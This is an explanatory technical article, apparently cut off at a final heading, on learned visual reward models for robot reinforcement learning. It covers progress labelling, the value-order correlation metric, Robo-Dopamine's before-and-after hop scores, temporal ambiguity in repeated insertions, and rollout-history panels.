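# Learned visual reward models for robot reinforcement learning: temporal ambiguity, unfamiliar states and misleading rewards

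## What a visual reward model does in robot reinforcement learning

A visual reward model is a trained model that scores how well a robot performs a task, based on camera images and a description of the task. It is mainly used in reinforcement learning, in which a robot attempts a task many times and an algorithm adjusts the robot's behaviour to earn a higher numerical score, called the reward. In a simulator, a program can compute the reward from the exact position of every object. A robot at a kitchen table has cameras and joint sensors but doesn't have those exact positions, so someone must either add sensors to the scene or train a model to judge from the images.

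### Policies, rollouts and rewards

Suppose a robot arm is given the instruction "put both cans in the box". Its *policy* is the function that turns its current observation into an action, such as moving the arm slightly or closing the gripper. One attempt from start to finish is a *rollout*, also called a trajectory or an episode. A *demonstration* is a recording of the task done properly, usually by a person steering the arm remotely. Many current policies are *vision-language-action (VLA) policies*, which map camera images and an instruction to actions and build on a vision-language model, a network pretrained on images and text.

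Training often begins with imitation, where the policy learns to copy demonstrations. Imitation can stall on tasks that need precision or long coordination, and Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reward Models*, use reinforcement learning to refine the policy from there. The algorithm looks for the policy π with the highest expected return:

J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ rₜ ]

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, the discount factor γ (between 0 and 1) makes later rewards count for less, and the average is over the rollouts that π produces. The task enters the formula only through rₜ, so an error in the reward leads the robot to learn the wrong behavior.

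The simplest reward is *sparse*. It is 1 when both cans lie in the box and 0 at every other moment. It is hard to get wrong, but learning from it is slow. If the starting policy manages each of four steps (grasp, place, grasp, place) three times in ten, it finishes the whole task in about one in 120 rollouts. Every other rollout earns zero, whether the arm dropped the second can on the rim of the box or never moved. In the survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe this as the basic weakness of a terminal success signal, which cannot distinguish an action that advances the task from one that changes nothing or undoes earlier work. They add that the problem grows with the length of the task. In *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning*, Verghese and Atkeson (2026) write that reinforcement learning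 is most wasteful during this early exploration, and they give their robot ten demonstrations of each task to shorten it.

A *dense* reward gives feedback throughout a task, for instance a little credit as the gripper nears a can and more as the can rises from the table. Engineers can write such a reward by hand. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin et al., 2026) gives the example of a bowl that belongs on a plate. The reward combines the distance to the target with a success condition, which requires the bowl to rest on the plate with the gripper open. That condition doesn't work for a task with cans and a box, and every task added to a general-purpose policy needs another one.

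The formula also needs the position of the bowl, and real-world tasks lack this privileged information, as Ma, Sodhani and colleagues (2022) point out in *Towards Universal Visual Reward and Representation via Value-Implicit Pre-Training*. Several systems in the survey by Zhang and colleagues have a language model write the reward code, but the code still has to read object positions from somewhere.

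### Progress labels from the clock

Training a visual reward model takes images paired with correct scores, and few laboratories can afford to have people score every frame. The usual substitute is the clock. Take a successful demonstration, number its T frames from 0 to T − 1, and give frame i the label

yᵢ = i / (T − 1)

A five-frame demonstration gets the progress labels 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The model learns to predict these labels from the images and the instruction.

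Systems label frames differently. *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners* (Ma, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) and *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) count frames from 1 and label frame t as t/T, so the first frame gets 1/T instead of 0. Wu and colleagues sample eleven frames per episode and label them 0.0, 0.1 and so on up to 1.0. *Event2Reward* (2026) uses (uₜ − u_b)/(u_S − u_b), where u is time, b is the first usable observation and S is the moment of completion. If the frames are evenly spaced from start to completion, this equals i/(T − 1).

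*Event2Reward* also excludes frames recorded after the task is complete. This is sensible because Liang and colleagues report that, in some datasets, the operator kept recording for several frames after the task was done. A naive label would then give a finished task a value below 1. They checked ten trajectories from each data source to find where the task really ended.

All these labels rest on the assumption that time passed equals work done. Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2026) show in *UR-VC* that under t/T, two labels H frames apart always differ by H/T, wherever in the demonstration they fall. Lowering a can into the box therefore gets exactly as much credit as pausing or letting the can slip from the gripper over the same length of time. A failed grasp and its retry both count as progress.

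Labels based on the fraction of time elapsed can also differ between demonstrations for similar frames. If one operator grasps the first can 5 seconds into a 20-second demonstration, and another hesitates for 10 seconds and grasps it 15 seconds into a 30-second one, the two frames may look the same but have labels of 0.25 and 0.5. Zhao and colleagues warn that a model trained on such labels may fit the difference using incidental cues such as texture or motion speed. Counting the frames left until the end does not solve the problem, because, as Verghese and Atkeson note, one hesitation then lowers the value of every frame before it.

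Zhao and colleagues took 150 episodes of a two-armed robot flattening and folding garments and replaced each frame's time-based label with the average label of similar-looking frames from other episodes, using at most one frame per episode. By the corrected labels, progress fell by more than 0.02 over roughly the next 1.7 seconds for 13.4% of frames. In one episode, a slipping grasp put wrinkles back into the cloth while the time-based label kept rising. The 13.4% is an estimate, because these recordings have no true progress labels, and it depends on similar images showing similar states. The corrected labels still correlate with time at 0.98, partly because the method caps each correction at 0.3. Elapsed time is therefore a fair guide to the overall course of a successful demonstration, but a poor guide to the moments when something goes wrong.

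The recipe doesn't specify values for failed rollouts. The last frame of a failure should not get a 1, and its correct value depends on how far the robot got and how much of that progress it then undid. This is one reason successful demonstrations dominate the training data.

### What the score can mean

Models called "reward models" return quite different quantities. Liang and colleagues sort 114 methods by the question each output answers. The differences are clearest when something goes wrong, as in the table below, where the robot places the first can in the box and then knocks it out.

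| Question | Typical output | Right response when the placed can falls out |
|---|---|---|
| Is the task done? | Success probability, or yes/no | No change: it was not done before either |
| How far along is it? | Progress from 0 to 1 | A drop, from about 0.5 towards 0 |
| Which is better? | A preference between two states or rollouts | The earlier state beats the later one |
| What return is still expected? | Predicted future reward | Little change, if the policy usually recovers |

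Expected return differs from the other three in that it depends on who is acting. It is written

V^π(oₜ) = E[ Σₖ γᵏ rₜ₊ₖ ]

for a policy π that carries on from observation oₜ. The same image of a can on the table has a high expected return under a skilled policy and a low one under a clumsy policy, although the task is equally far along in both cases. The literature blurs the distinction, since many authors call a progress estimate a "value". There is some justification for this. If the reward is −1 at every step until the goal, expected return amounts to a discounted count of the steps still to go, and progress by the clock is a rescaled version of such a count.

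Some systems return more than one quantity. Robometer, by Liang and colleagues, has separate outputs for progress, success and preference on one shared network. Wu and colleagues train three separate models for comparison, progress and completion, and do not assume that adding their scores gives a meaningful total. Preferences make failed recordings usable for training, because a person or a script can rank a demonstration above a failed rollout without assigning the failure a number. A model can also compare two observations from a single execution, taken before and after some stretch of work, and give the pair a signed score, or *hop*.

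### From goal images to general reward models

The line of work behind today's models is short. In 2022 Ma and colleagues presented VIP, which takes a photograph of the finished task as its goal. A network φ turns each image into a vector, and the score of an observation o is its negative distance to the goal image g:

S(o; g) = −‖φ(o) − φ(g)‖

The reward for a step is the change in S. VIP trained φ on a large collection of first-person videos of people, with no robot data. A standard trajectory optimiser using VIP's reward solved about 30% of the test tasks, and about 45% with a larger search budget. With the same extra budget, rewards from other pretrained networks led to worse results, because the optimiser exploited flaws in them. A year later, *LIV* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) extended the method so that a sentence could replace the goal image.

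GVL (Ma et al., 2024) involves no training. It gives a general vision-language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, 30 frames of a video and asks what percentage of the task is complete in each. When the frames were in order, the estimates tended to rise steadily whatever the robot had done. Shuffling all frames except the first made the estimates far more informative. The first frame stayed in place because many robot videos are just as plausible backwards, so without it the model could not recover the direction of time. GVL needs the whole video, so it is better suited to sorting recordings than to scoring a rollout in progress.

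VIP, LIV and GVL now matter mainly as the origin of ideas and metrics that later systems kept. In 2025 and 2026 the field moved to vision-language models trained specifically as reward models on data from many tasks and robots. Liang and colleagues trained Robometer on more than a million trajectories, including failures, from 21 robot platforms. It scores each frame using only that frame and earlier ones, so it can run during a rollout. *Robo-Dopamine 2.0* (2026) conditions its scores on what has already happened in the rollout and adds training on unfamiliar states. Both changes address weaknesses that a larger dataset of successful demonstrations would not fix.

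### Look-alike states and unfamiliar states

A task is *partially observable* when the current observation is not enough to determine the task's state. If a robot is putting two cans into a deep box, its reach for the second can may look almost exactly like its reach for the first, because the walls of the box hide the can already inside. Zhang and colleagues use a similar case to argue that progress is hidden, depends on the history of the execution, and cannot simply be read off an image. *Temporal ambiguity* occurs when observations that look alike belong to different points of a task.

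More data of the same kind does not help. Suppose the first reach has the label 0.1 and the second 0.6, both occur equally often, and the images are indistinguishable. A model that receives one image and minimises squared error will predict the average, 0.35, which is wrong both times. The labels are correct and the training has worked as it should, but the model lacks the *rollout history*, the observations the robot has already made in the current execution.

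A separate difficulty is *out-of-distribution (OOD) states*, which are unlike those in the reward model's training data. Some are harmless, such as a scene with a new tablecloth, while others are failures, such as a gripper that closes on air and travels to the box empty. Demonstrations contain few empty grasps, but a policy that explores produces many. Liang and colleagues list failures from exploration and accumulated execution errors among the inputs that reward models frequently receive in use. Since training data consist mostly of successes, a model may reward an attempt that looks like the demonstrations but doesn't achieve the same result, a risk that Verghese and Atkeson raise for rewards learned from human video. The set of unfamiliar states also changes as the policy learns, so a reward model that judged earlier rollouts well may have to score different mistakes later.

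### Value-order correlation and the clock-only control

Much of the evidence on these models relies on a single metric, *value-order correlation* (VOC), which some papers call visual order consistency. Ma and colleagues introduced it with GVL as the rank correlation between the predicted values v₁, …, v_T for a video's frames and their order in time. It ranges from −1 to 1 and equals 1 when every later frame scores higher than every earlier one. Some later work, including the benchmark of Liang and colleagues, instead uses the Pearson correlation between predicted values and elapsed time, so figures from different papers are not always comparable.

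VOC is appealing because it needs only the videos, with no extra labels. Its weakness is that it relies on the same assumption as the training labels, that progress increases with time. For example, if the robot loses its grip at the third frame of a five-frame rollout and then recovers, true progress might be 0, 0.4, 0.1, 0.5 and 1. A model that predicts these values perfectly gets a rank correlation of 0.9, lower than the score of 1 for a model that ignores the images and counts frames.

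Liang and colleagues ran this comparison as a control in their benchmark of real robot executions. A predictor given only the normalised elapsed time reached a VOC of 1.000 on the successful executions, while the best of the reward models and general vision-language models they tested reached 0.929. It detected none of the moments when a task lost progress, and its final scores could not rank a complete execution above a failed one.

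A low VOC on successful videos is still strong evidence against a reward model, because a model that cannot put the frames of a clean demonstration in order is unlikely to be useful as a reward. A high VOC is much weaker evidence in a model's favour. *Robo-Dopamine 2.0* reports many of its gains in VOC, at values above 0.9, but a model that tracked only elapsed time would score at least as well on successful videos played forwards.

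## Scoring a before-and-after pair, and where it goes wrong

Comparing two moments in a task is often easier than grading one of them. It is hard to tell from one image of a gripper just above a can whether progress is 0.15 or 0.2, but a second image, with the gripper closed around the can, makes it clear that the robot has advanced. Several reward models therefore score a *before-after pair*, two observations from one execution, and combine many such scores into an estimate of progress. This works only if the images show how far the task has progressed.

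### The design of Robo-Dopamine

In *Robo-Dopamine*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a pairwise model of this kind on a vision-language model, in versions with 3 and 8 billion parameters. Each query contains a description of the task and eight images. Two are reference images from the front camera, one of the task just starting and one of the task completed, and they may come from a different run. The other six show the robot before and after a stretch of work, each time from a front camera and a camera on each wrist. The model outputs a whole-number percentage between −100% and +100%.

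The wrist cameras are included because a gripper often hides its fingertips from the front camera. Under the prompt's rules, the wrist views usually determine whether a grasp is valid, and a failure visible in any view outweighs the others. If the evidence is inconclusive, the model should output 0%.

The training labels are somewhat better than labels based only on elapsed time. Annotators mark keyframes that split each demonstration into sub-tasks. Tan and colleagues then sample the same number of points from every sub-task, number all the points from 0 to M, and give point i the progress Φ = i/M. If a robot takes 5 seconds to grasp a can and 15 seconds to lower it into a box, both sub-tasks add the same amount of progress. Within a sub-task, the labels still depend on elapsed time.

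The resulting dataset has 35 million training samples from about 3,400 hours of video. Roughly 60% of the raw frames come from real robots, 26% from videos of people and 13% from simulation. Pairs drawn at random would mostly show small steps forward, so the sampling procedure sorts candidates into 25 score bins, fills the bins evenly and varies the time between the two observations within each bin. It creates falls in progress by taking two observations of a demonstration in reverse order. The training data therefore contains large setbacks as often as small advances, but most of these setbacks come from reversing successful work.

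About 5% of the samples are *zero-hop* pairs, in which the two observations come from almost the same moment and the pair is labeled 0. This teaches the model not to predict progress when nothing has changed, but also to treat similar-looking views as equally far along, which is a problem in some tasks.

### How a hop measures progress

The label of a pair is its *hop*, the change in progress as a fraction of the room left in that direction. For a pair that goes from observation p to observation q, it is

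H(p, q) = (Φ_q − Φ_p) / (1 − Φ_p)  if progress rises or stays the same

H(p, q) = (Φ_q − Φ_p) / Φ_p  if progress falls

The formula divides a rise in progress by the progress remaining, and a fall by the progress already made. A robot that goes from 0.4 to 0.7 gains 0.3 of the remaining 0.6, so the hop is +0.50. If it then falls back to 0.4, it loses 0.3 of its 0.7 progress, so the hop is −0.43. A hop of +1 always means the task is finished, and −1 means the robot is back at the start.

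This scaling gives more weight to the end of a task. In a demonstration with 50 equal steps, the first step is a hop of 2%, the twenty-sixth a hop of 4% and the last a hop of 100%. That suits an insertion, where success depends on the last few millimetres. Small changes at the start of a long task are harder to detect because the model outputs whole percentages. The first step of a 400-step demonstration is a hop of 0.25%, which rounds to zero, so the two observations need to be further apart.

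To recover progress from a hop, one reverses the calculation:

Φ_new = Φ_old + H × (1 − Φ_old)  if H ≥ 0

Φ_new = Φ_old + H × Φ_old  if H < 0

A positive hop covers part of the distance to 1, and a negative hop covers part of the distance to 0. From a progress estimate of 0.4, a hop of +0.50 leads to 0.4 + 0.50 × 0.6 = 0.7, and a hop of −0.43 then leads back to 0.4. Repeating this for each new observation produces a progress curve that always stays between 0 and 1. Adding plain differences can take the estimate outside that range. For example, a predicted gain of 0.15 added to an estimate of 0.9 gives 1.05.

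A curve that stays in range can still be wrong. Suppose the robot stands still at the start and the model returns +0.05 for every new pair. After 20 pairs, the estimated progress is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 0.64, and after 59 pairs it passes 0.95. To limit this drift, Tan and colleagues average the chained estimate with two others that don't depend on earlier answers. One compares the current observation with the start and the other compares it with the goal:

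Φ_F = H(start, now)

Φ_B = 1 + H(goal, now)

For example, if the previous estimate was 0.4 and the model returns +0.55 for the latest step, the chained estimate is 0.73. If the hop from the start is +0.66, the second estimate is 0.66, and if the hop from the goal is −0.29, the third is 0.71. The average of the three is 0.70. In a test on three real-world tasks, policies trained with the averaged estimate succeeded 85.0% of the time. The success rate was 70.0% with the chained estimate alone, 65.7% with the comparison to the start alone and 62.5% with the comparison to the goal alone.

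An optional check gives an update less weight when Φ_F and Φ_B differ, since they tend to differ in unfamiliar states. The larger the gap relative to their mean, the less the update changes the progress estimate. With the sensitivity setting from the simulation experiments, estimates of 0.48 and 0.52 give the update a weight of 0.88, while estimates of 0.3 and 0.7 give it a weight of almost zero.

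### What the first version achieved

Tan and colleagues tested how well the model judges outcomes in 180 real rollouts of three tasks: stacking blocks, folding clothes and clearing a desktop. A third of the rollouts succeeded, a third succeeded partly and a third failed. The 8-billion-parameter model classified 92.8% of them correctly with all cameras and 83.9% with one camera. GPT-5, a general-purpose model from 2025, also reached 83.9% and tended to mistake near misses for successes.

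On test videos with densely sampled frames, Robo-Dopamine's average value-order correlation was 0.94, compared with 0.33 for VLAC, an earlier pairwise model, and 0.13 for GVL. The comparison favours Robo-Dopamine because the videos came from held-out parts of datasets it had trained on.

Policies trained with the reward provide better evidence. Tan and colleagues adapted the reward model to each of eight real-world tasks with a single demonstration per task. The policies then reached an average success rate of 95.2% with about 150 rollouts per task, compared with 68.0% for a sparse reward and 9.8% for imitating 50 demonstrations. An operator stepped in when the robot was about to do something unsafe, so the reward was not the only source of guidance. In simulation, the final success rates were nearly the same, 81.0% with the dense reward and 79.9% with the sparse one. The dense reward mainly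 sped up learning there, with policies reaching 80% of their final success rate in 395 rollouts instead of 560.

### Pairs compared with single frames

Liu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *TimeRewarder*, use a simpler score for pairs. For frames u and v of a demonstration with T frames, the label is the signed distance in time:

d(u, v) = (v − u) / (T − 1)

A step from 0.4 to 0.7 gets +0.3, and the step back gets −0.3. Equal distances get equal scores wherever they occur, so a round trip adds up to zero. The hops for the same two steps are +0.50 and −0.43, which add up to +0.07. This is a problem if hops are used directly as a reward. Chaining the hops avoids it, because converting them back into progress values gives 0.4 again at the end of the round trip.

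TimeRewarder needs neither a goal image nor a task description. Liu and colleagues trained a separate model for each of ten simulated manipulation tasks from the Meta-World benchmark, using 100 successful videos per task. During reinforcement learning, the robot's reward was the predicted distance between consecutive frames plus a bonus for success. This reward produced the highest success rate and the fastest learning of the methods compared on nine of the ten tasks. It also beat the benchmark's hand-written dense reward on nine.

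The researchers also trained a variant that predicts the position of a single frame, and it performed worse than the pairwise model. One likely reason is that a pair of frames can be reversed to give a training example with a negative score, while a single frame from a successful video cannot. When the researchers removed the reversed pairs, the pairwise model scored failed grasps as partial successes, and performance dropped sharply on two tasks, pushing a kettle with a stick and putting a basketball in a basket.

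Pairs also provide more training examples from a small dataset, since fifty frames yield 2,450 ordered pairs. A feature that appears unchanged in both images, such as a patterned tablecloth, cannot explain a change between them. Two frames taken close together in time also show the direction of a movement, whereas half-closed fingers in a single image could belong to a grasp or a release.

However, Zhang and colleagues point out that local comparisons can miss dependencies over a long task, and that errors build up when the comparisons are chained together. Averaging several estimates reduces this error. Missed dependencies are harder to fix because the information may not be in either image.

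### How one view can belong to several points of a task

TimeRewarder's labels make sense only if each observation identifies the phase of the task, as Liu and colleagues state in their theoretical analysis. Temporal ambiguity breaks this condition. *Robo-Dopamine 2.0* lists three causes: hidden contact events, repeated phases and reordered subgoals. The drawer example in *TimeRewarder* illustrates a fourth, a hand that retraces its path.

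Contact is often not visible in camera images. From the front, a gripper that has closed on a can may look the same as one that has closed just behind it, though only the first is ready to lift the can. Similarly, the camera may not resolve the millimetre between a plug resting on its socket and one firmly inside it.

A before-and-after pair of images is ambiguous when the task repeats an action that leaves no visible change. Tan and colleagues give the example of scrubbing a test tube, where progress depends on the number of strokes and each stroke looks like the one before. They acknowledge that still images cannot show progress in such cases and suggest continuous video for future work.

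Doing subgoals in a different order has a similar effect across demonstrations. Suppose a robot has to wipe a table that already looks clean and put a cup away. Both orders are correct, and the images of the hand approaching the cup are the same in each. But the reach for the cup comes at a progress of 0.5 when the demonstration starts with the wiping and at 0 when it starts with the cup.

The fourth cause, retraction, occurs in almost every task in which a hand puts something down. Liu and colleagues describe a sequence of six observations, o₀, o₁, o₂, o₃, o₁ and o_g. The hand is at o₁ first when it reaches to open a drawer, 4 steps from the goal, and again when it withdraws after placing an object, 1 step from the goal. As with the two reaches into the deep box, a model that minimises squared error predicts the average, 2.5 steps.

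| Observation | True steps to the goal | Predicted steps |
|---|---|---|
| o₀ | 5 | 5 |
| o₁, reaching for the drawer | 4 | 2.5 |
| o₂ | 3 | 3 |
| o₃ | 2 | 2 |
| o₁, withdrawing the hand | 1 | 2.5 |
| o_g | 0 | 0 |

By these predictions, the robot gets further from the goal when it moves from its first reach to o₂ and again when it withdraws its hand, even though both movements are necessary. The last step then seems to cover 2.5 steps at once.

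TimeRewarder divides the range of possible distances into 20 bins and learns a probability for each, instead of minimising squared error. This doesn't solve the problem, because the best prediction for o₁ puts half of the probability near 4 steps and half near 1, and the weighted average of the bins is again 2.5. The two peaks would be a useful sign of ambiguity, but the reward uses only this average.

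The two observations in the drawer example are identical only if the camera cannot see the drawer properly, because an open drawer usually looks different from a closed one.

### Four identical insertions

In a task with identical rounds, even a good view of the whole scene is not enough to tell how far the task has progressed. *Robo-Dopamine 2.0* includes a real-robot test in which an arm has to fit a block with four holes onto four pegs, four times in a row. If each insertion counts as a quarter of the task, and the arm holds the block just above the pegs halfway through each round, the same view occurs at progress 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875.

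The prediction is again the average, 0.5. Its errors in the four rounds are 0.375, 0.125, 0.125 and 0.375 in size, and the root-mean-square error is

√[(0.375² + 0.125² + 0.125² + 0.375²) / 4] ≈ 0.28

For K rounds, the error on images of the block above the pegs is √[(K² − 1)/12] / K, which is already 0.25 for two rounds. A model that always output 0.5, whatever its cameras showed, would have an overall error of 0.29, so these images are almost useless for estimating progress.

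A model that picks the most likely percentage instead of an average does no better. If it picks 0.375, for example, which is one of the four values, it is exactly right in the second round, but its root-mean-square error over all four rounds is 0.31.

Comparing with the start and the goal doesn't help either. For this view, the correct hops from the start are 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875, which average 0.5. The correct hops from the goal average −0.5, which also gives a progress of 0.5. Φ_F and Φ_B agree, so the consistency check would treat the estimate as reliable. The check can detect disagreement in an unfamiliar state, but here the state is familiar and both estimates are wrong in the same way.

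### When the pair itself misleads

The block is above the pegs in both the first round and the second, and the two images look identical. Progress rises from 0.125 to 0.375 between them, so the correct hop is 0.25/0.875, or +0.29. The model returns zero because the prompt and the zero-hop examples lead it to score identical images that way. It also returns zero between the first round and the fourth, where the correct hop is +0.86. Zero is right for two images taken moments apart, but the input doesn't include how much time has passed or what happened in between.

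Robo-Dopamine makes such comparisons routinely, because one of its three estimates always compares the current scene with the starting scene. When the third round begins, half of the task is complete, but the scene may look the same as it did at the start. If so, that estimate will be close to 0. At the end of the first round, the block sits on the pegs as it does in an image of the finished task, so the comparison with the goal may give a value close to 1 when the correct value is 0.25.

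Scoring pairs can also penalize a necessary movement. In the drawer sequence, progress is 0.6 at o₃ and 0.8 when the hand has withdrawn to o₁, so the correct hop is +0.50. But the training data also contain reversed pairs. One of them goes from o₃ back to the first o₁, where progress was 0.2, and its label is −0.67. The two pairs consist of the same images in the same order. If they occur equally often, the prediction with the smallest squared error is −0.08, so the robot gets a negative score for taking its hand out of the drawer.

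The reversed pairs, which gave the model its examples of lost progress, cause the contradiction here. TimeRewarder has the same problem. It labels the two pairs +1 step and −2 steps, which average −0.5. It more often samples frames that are close together, which moves the average nearer to zero but leaves it far from the correct +1.

Results on the real robot fit this explanation. In the repeated insertions of *Robo-Dopamine 2.0*, progress estimates from static pairs jumped up and down at the recurring views. Adding a reward based on static pairs to the existing reward for each completed insertion brought no improvement. The robot completed 46 of 80 insertions after 200 training episodes with the added reward, and 48 of 80 after 300 episodes without it. Each condition had only one training run, so the difference between 46 and 48 means little. But a dense reward is supposed to make learning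 much easier, and there was no sign of a large benefit.

### Why more of the same data does not help

A standard decomposition of squared error shows why more demonstrations leave these errors in place. If x is the model's input, y the true progress and f(x) the prediction, then

E[(y − f(x))²] = E[(f(x) − E[y | x])²] + E[Var(y | x)]

The first term on the right measures how far the predictions are from the best possible answer for each input. More demonstrations reduce it, and a larger network or longer training may too. The second term measures how much true progress varies among cases with the same input. It doesn't contain f, so no choice of model can change it. For the block above the pegs, it is 0.078, the square of 0.28. A hundred thousand demonstrations would give a more precise estimate of the best answer, 0.5, but wouldn't reduce this term.

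Training error can hide this. Real images are never identical, so a large network may learn that the light was slightly different in the third round of one recording, or that the block had shifted a little in the gripper. It can then reproduce the training labels almost perfectly without learning anything that applies to other recordings. The error has to be measured on rollouts the model has not seen.

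Adding a count of completed insertions to the input x, however, makes the four cases distinguishable, and the second term falls to zero. The count could come from a sensor, the robot's control program, or the rollout history.

### How to detect temporal ambiguity

A developer can look for temporal ambiguity before training a reward model. They first collect a few dozen successful rollouts and label each frame with its phase, such as "second insertion, block above the pegs". A pretrained image encoder turns the camera views for each frame into a vector. For every frame, the developer then searches for the most similar frames from other phases. If close matches have very different progress values, the input is ambiguous, and the spread of those values is a rough estimate of the error that will remain after training.

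The phase labels matter because an operator's hesitation can also give similar frames different values. Averaging over many demonstrations is sensible for this kind of noise within a single phase, but averaging over frames from different phases produces the 0.5 that is wrong in every round.

An image encoder may also overlook a small but decisive detail, such as the gap between a plug and its socket. One way to check is to show a few people the matched frames, without the rest of the video, and ask them to name the phase. If they do no better than guessing, the images probably don't contain enough information to identify the phase. If they do better, the problem lies in the model or its training, and more data may well help.

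Once a reward model exists, the matched frames can test it directly. Frame A is from the first round and frame B is from the second, and the model scores three pairs: start to A, start to B, and A to B. If the first two scores are equal and the third is zero, the model cannot tell the rounds apart.

An average over many videos can miss the problem. The model in *Robo-Dopamine 2.0* reached a value-order correlation of 0.984 without history, on test videos meant to require temporal memory. A model that could identify only the position within a round would score about 0.25 on four identical rounds. Most of the test videos must therefore contain enough visual evidence to put the frames in order, at least when the model chains many comparisons. The result provides little evidence about tasks whose rounds look exactly alike.

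### When a pair of observations is enough

Many tasks are not ambiguous in this way, and some ambiguity disappears with better sensors. A second camera may show that the drawer is open. Adding camera views, which helps when a hand or an arm blocks one view, raised Robo-Dopamine's score on outcome judgments from 83.9% to 92.8%. On the first-person human videos in its evaluation, the single-view and multi-view versions had the same value-order correlation.

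Proprioception, the robot's measurement of its own joints and gripper, can reveal contact that isn't visible in any camera image. If the fingers have closed completely, there is probably no can between them. Zhang and colleagues recommend combining images with proprioception, force and touch to detect such small physical changes, and Tan and colleagues suggest adding sound for events like the click of a latch. These signals distinguish a good grasp from an empty one, but they don't show how many times the robot has repeated an action. In the fourth insertion, the joints move through the same angles and the pegs push back with the same force as in the first.

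Repetition is also harmless if each round leaves a visible result. The eight real-world tasks in *Robo-Dopamine* include stacking three blocks, where the height of the stack shows how many the robot has placed, and putting two flowers in a vase. The strong results on these tasks are compatible with the failure on repeated insertions, because progress is visible in most of the eight tasks.

The simulation results in *Robo-Dopamine 2.0* support this distinction. On three tasks without deliberate repetition (placing a cup, placing a container on a plate and handing over a block), adding rollout history raised the average success rate from 72.2% to 75.1%. For the handover, the rate went from 57.0% to 57.1%. Each condition had only one training run, so gains this small could be due to chance. In the repeated insertions, adding history raised successes from 46 to 67 out of 80. However, history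 added 6.2 points in simulation when the reward model had also trained on failures and harmless variations, so its value there may depend on what else the model has learned.

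## Giving the model the history of the rollout

To tell apart the rounds of a repetitive task, a reward model needs some of the rollout history as input. A camera running at 30 frames per second produces 1,800 frames a minute, far more than a vision-language model can process each time it scores a step, so designers have to decide what to keep.

### Panels of earlier frames

*Robo-Dopamine 2.0*, which appeared in August 2026, still scores a before-after pair, but its input also includes *panels*, grids of frames from other moments of the rollout. For a pair observed at times t_b and t_a, the frames come from two stretches:

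before the pair: 0 ≤ t < min(t_b, t_a)

between its members: min(t_b, t_a) < t < max(t_b, t_a)

The software picks evenly spaced frames from each stretch and places them in a 3×3 grid in time order, left to right and top to bottom. If a stretch has too few frames, a fixed padding image fills the empty cells. The model receives images of the start and the goal, then the first grid, the "before" observation, the second grid and the "after" observation.

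The panels remove the contradiction in the drawer sequence o₀, o₁, o₂, o₃, o₁, o_g, where the pair o₃ and o₁ had one label for withdrawing the hand and another for running backwards to the first o₁. The two inputs now differ, so the model can learn a separate score for each. For the withdrawal, the first panel contains o₀, o₁ and o₂, and the second is empty. For the backward pair, the first panel contains only o₀, and the second contains o₂.

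During a rollout, the system makes the same three comparisons as the first version of Robo-Dopamine, and each comparison uses a different part of the history.

| Comparison | Frames before the pair | Frames between the two observations |
|---|---|---|
| Start → now | None | A sample of everything since the start |
| Previous observation → now | A sample of everything before the previous observation | Any frames between the two |
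| Goal → now | None | None |

At step 40, for example, the comparison with the start includes a panel showing roughly every fifth observation from steps 1 to 39. No comparison uses future frames, so the model can score the robot while it works.

The comparison with the goal gets no panels because the goal image is not an event in the rollout. The comparison therefore stays as ambiguous as before and still counts for a third of the final average. For the block above the pegs, it estimates progress at about 0.5 in every round. Even if the other two estimates are exactly right, the averages for the four rounds are 0.25, 0.42, 0.58 and 0.75, while the true values are 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. The averages are in the correct order, but they rise by a third less per round than the true values.

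The average can also fall as the task advances. After the first insertion, the scene already resembles the goal image, so the comparison with the goal may return a progress of 1. The average is then 0.5, although the true value is 0.25. When the arm next holds the block above the pegs, the average drops to 0.42.

Panels also hold a limited number of frames. With one 3×3 panel between the start and the current observation, nine frames have to represent the whole rollout so far. Near the end of a task with four rounds, that is a little over two frames per round. In a task with 20 rounds, most rounds would not appear. A larger grid would hold more frames but show each in less detail, because the model has a fixed budget for image data.

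### The repeated-insertion experiment

The real-robot experiment with repeated insertions in *Robo-Dopamine 2.0* provides the most direct evidence that history improves a reward. In each trial, the arm makes four attempts in a row and must align the block to within millimetres each time.

The policy first learned from 40 demonstrations that a person recorded by steering the arm. It then trained on the robot with ConRFT, which combines imitation with reinforcement learning. All five conditions rewarded each successful insertion, and four added a dense reward from a frozen reward model. The researchers had also tried rewarding the policy only after all four insertions were complete, but it did not learn.

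The conditions with a dense reward had 200 practice episodes, and the condition without one had 300. The researchers then ran 20 trials, or 80 attempts, per condition. "Failure training" in the table means the reward model was also trained on edited images of failures and harmless variations.

| Reward during practice | Practice episodes | Insertions out of 80 | Trials with all four insertions |
|---|---|---|---|
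| Reward per insertion only | 300 | 48 | 8 of 20 |
| + static pairs | 200 | 46 | 7 of 20 |
| + rollout history | 200 | 67 | 13 of 20 |
| + failure training, no history | 200 | 50 | 9 of 20 |
| + rollout history and failure training | 200 | 71 | 15 of 20 |

History added 21 insertions, with or without failure training. Failure training added four, with or without history. The progress curves also suggest that history helped, since the estimates followed the order of the four rounds more closely with it.

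The 80 attempts provide less information than 80 independent ones would. If the policy trained with static pairs had succeeded independently in 46 of 80 attempts, about two of its 20 trials would have been perfect, but seven were. Some trials evidently went well or badly as a whole, perhaps because of how the block lay in the gripper. It is therefore more cautious to compare whole trials, and 13 perfect trials against seven is a weaker result than 67 insertions against 46. If the two policies were equally good, a gap of at least six perfect trials would still appear in about one in nine such evaluations.

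However, the second comparison shows the same gap of six perfect trials. Across both comparisons, the policies with history had 28 perfect trials out of 40 and those without it had 16, a difference that chance in the evaluation would seldom produce. A larger uncertainty is that each condition was trained only once, and reinforcement learning on the same robot can turn out quite differently from one run to the next. Seeing the same gain twice makes luck a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out.

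A human operator also took over when an action was unsafe or likely to fail, following the same rules in every condition. Each policy learned from these corrections, so part of its skill came from the operator.

The experiment didn't test giving the reward model a count of successful insertions instead of the panels. The system already gives a reward after each one, so a few lines of code could keep the count. If a count worked as well as the panels, it would be the better choice for this task, because it needs less computation and doesn't depend on what the cameras show. Panels would still be useful where no sensor detects that a step is complete.

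### Estimating the stage before the progress

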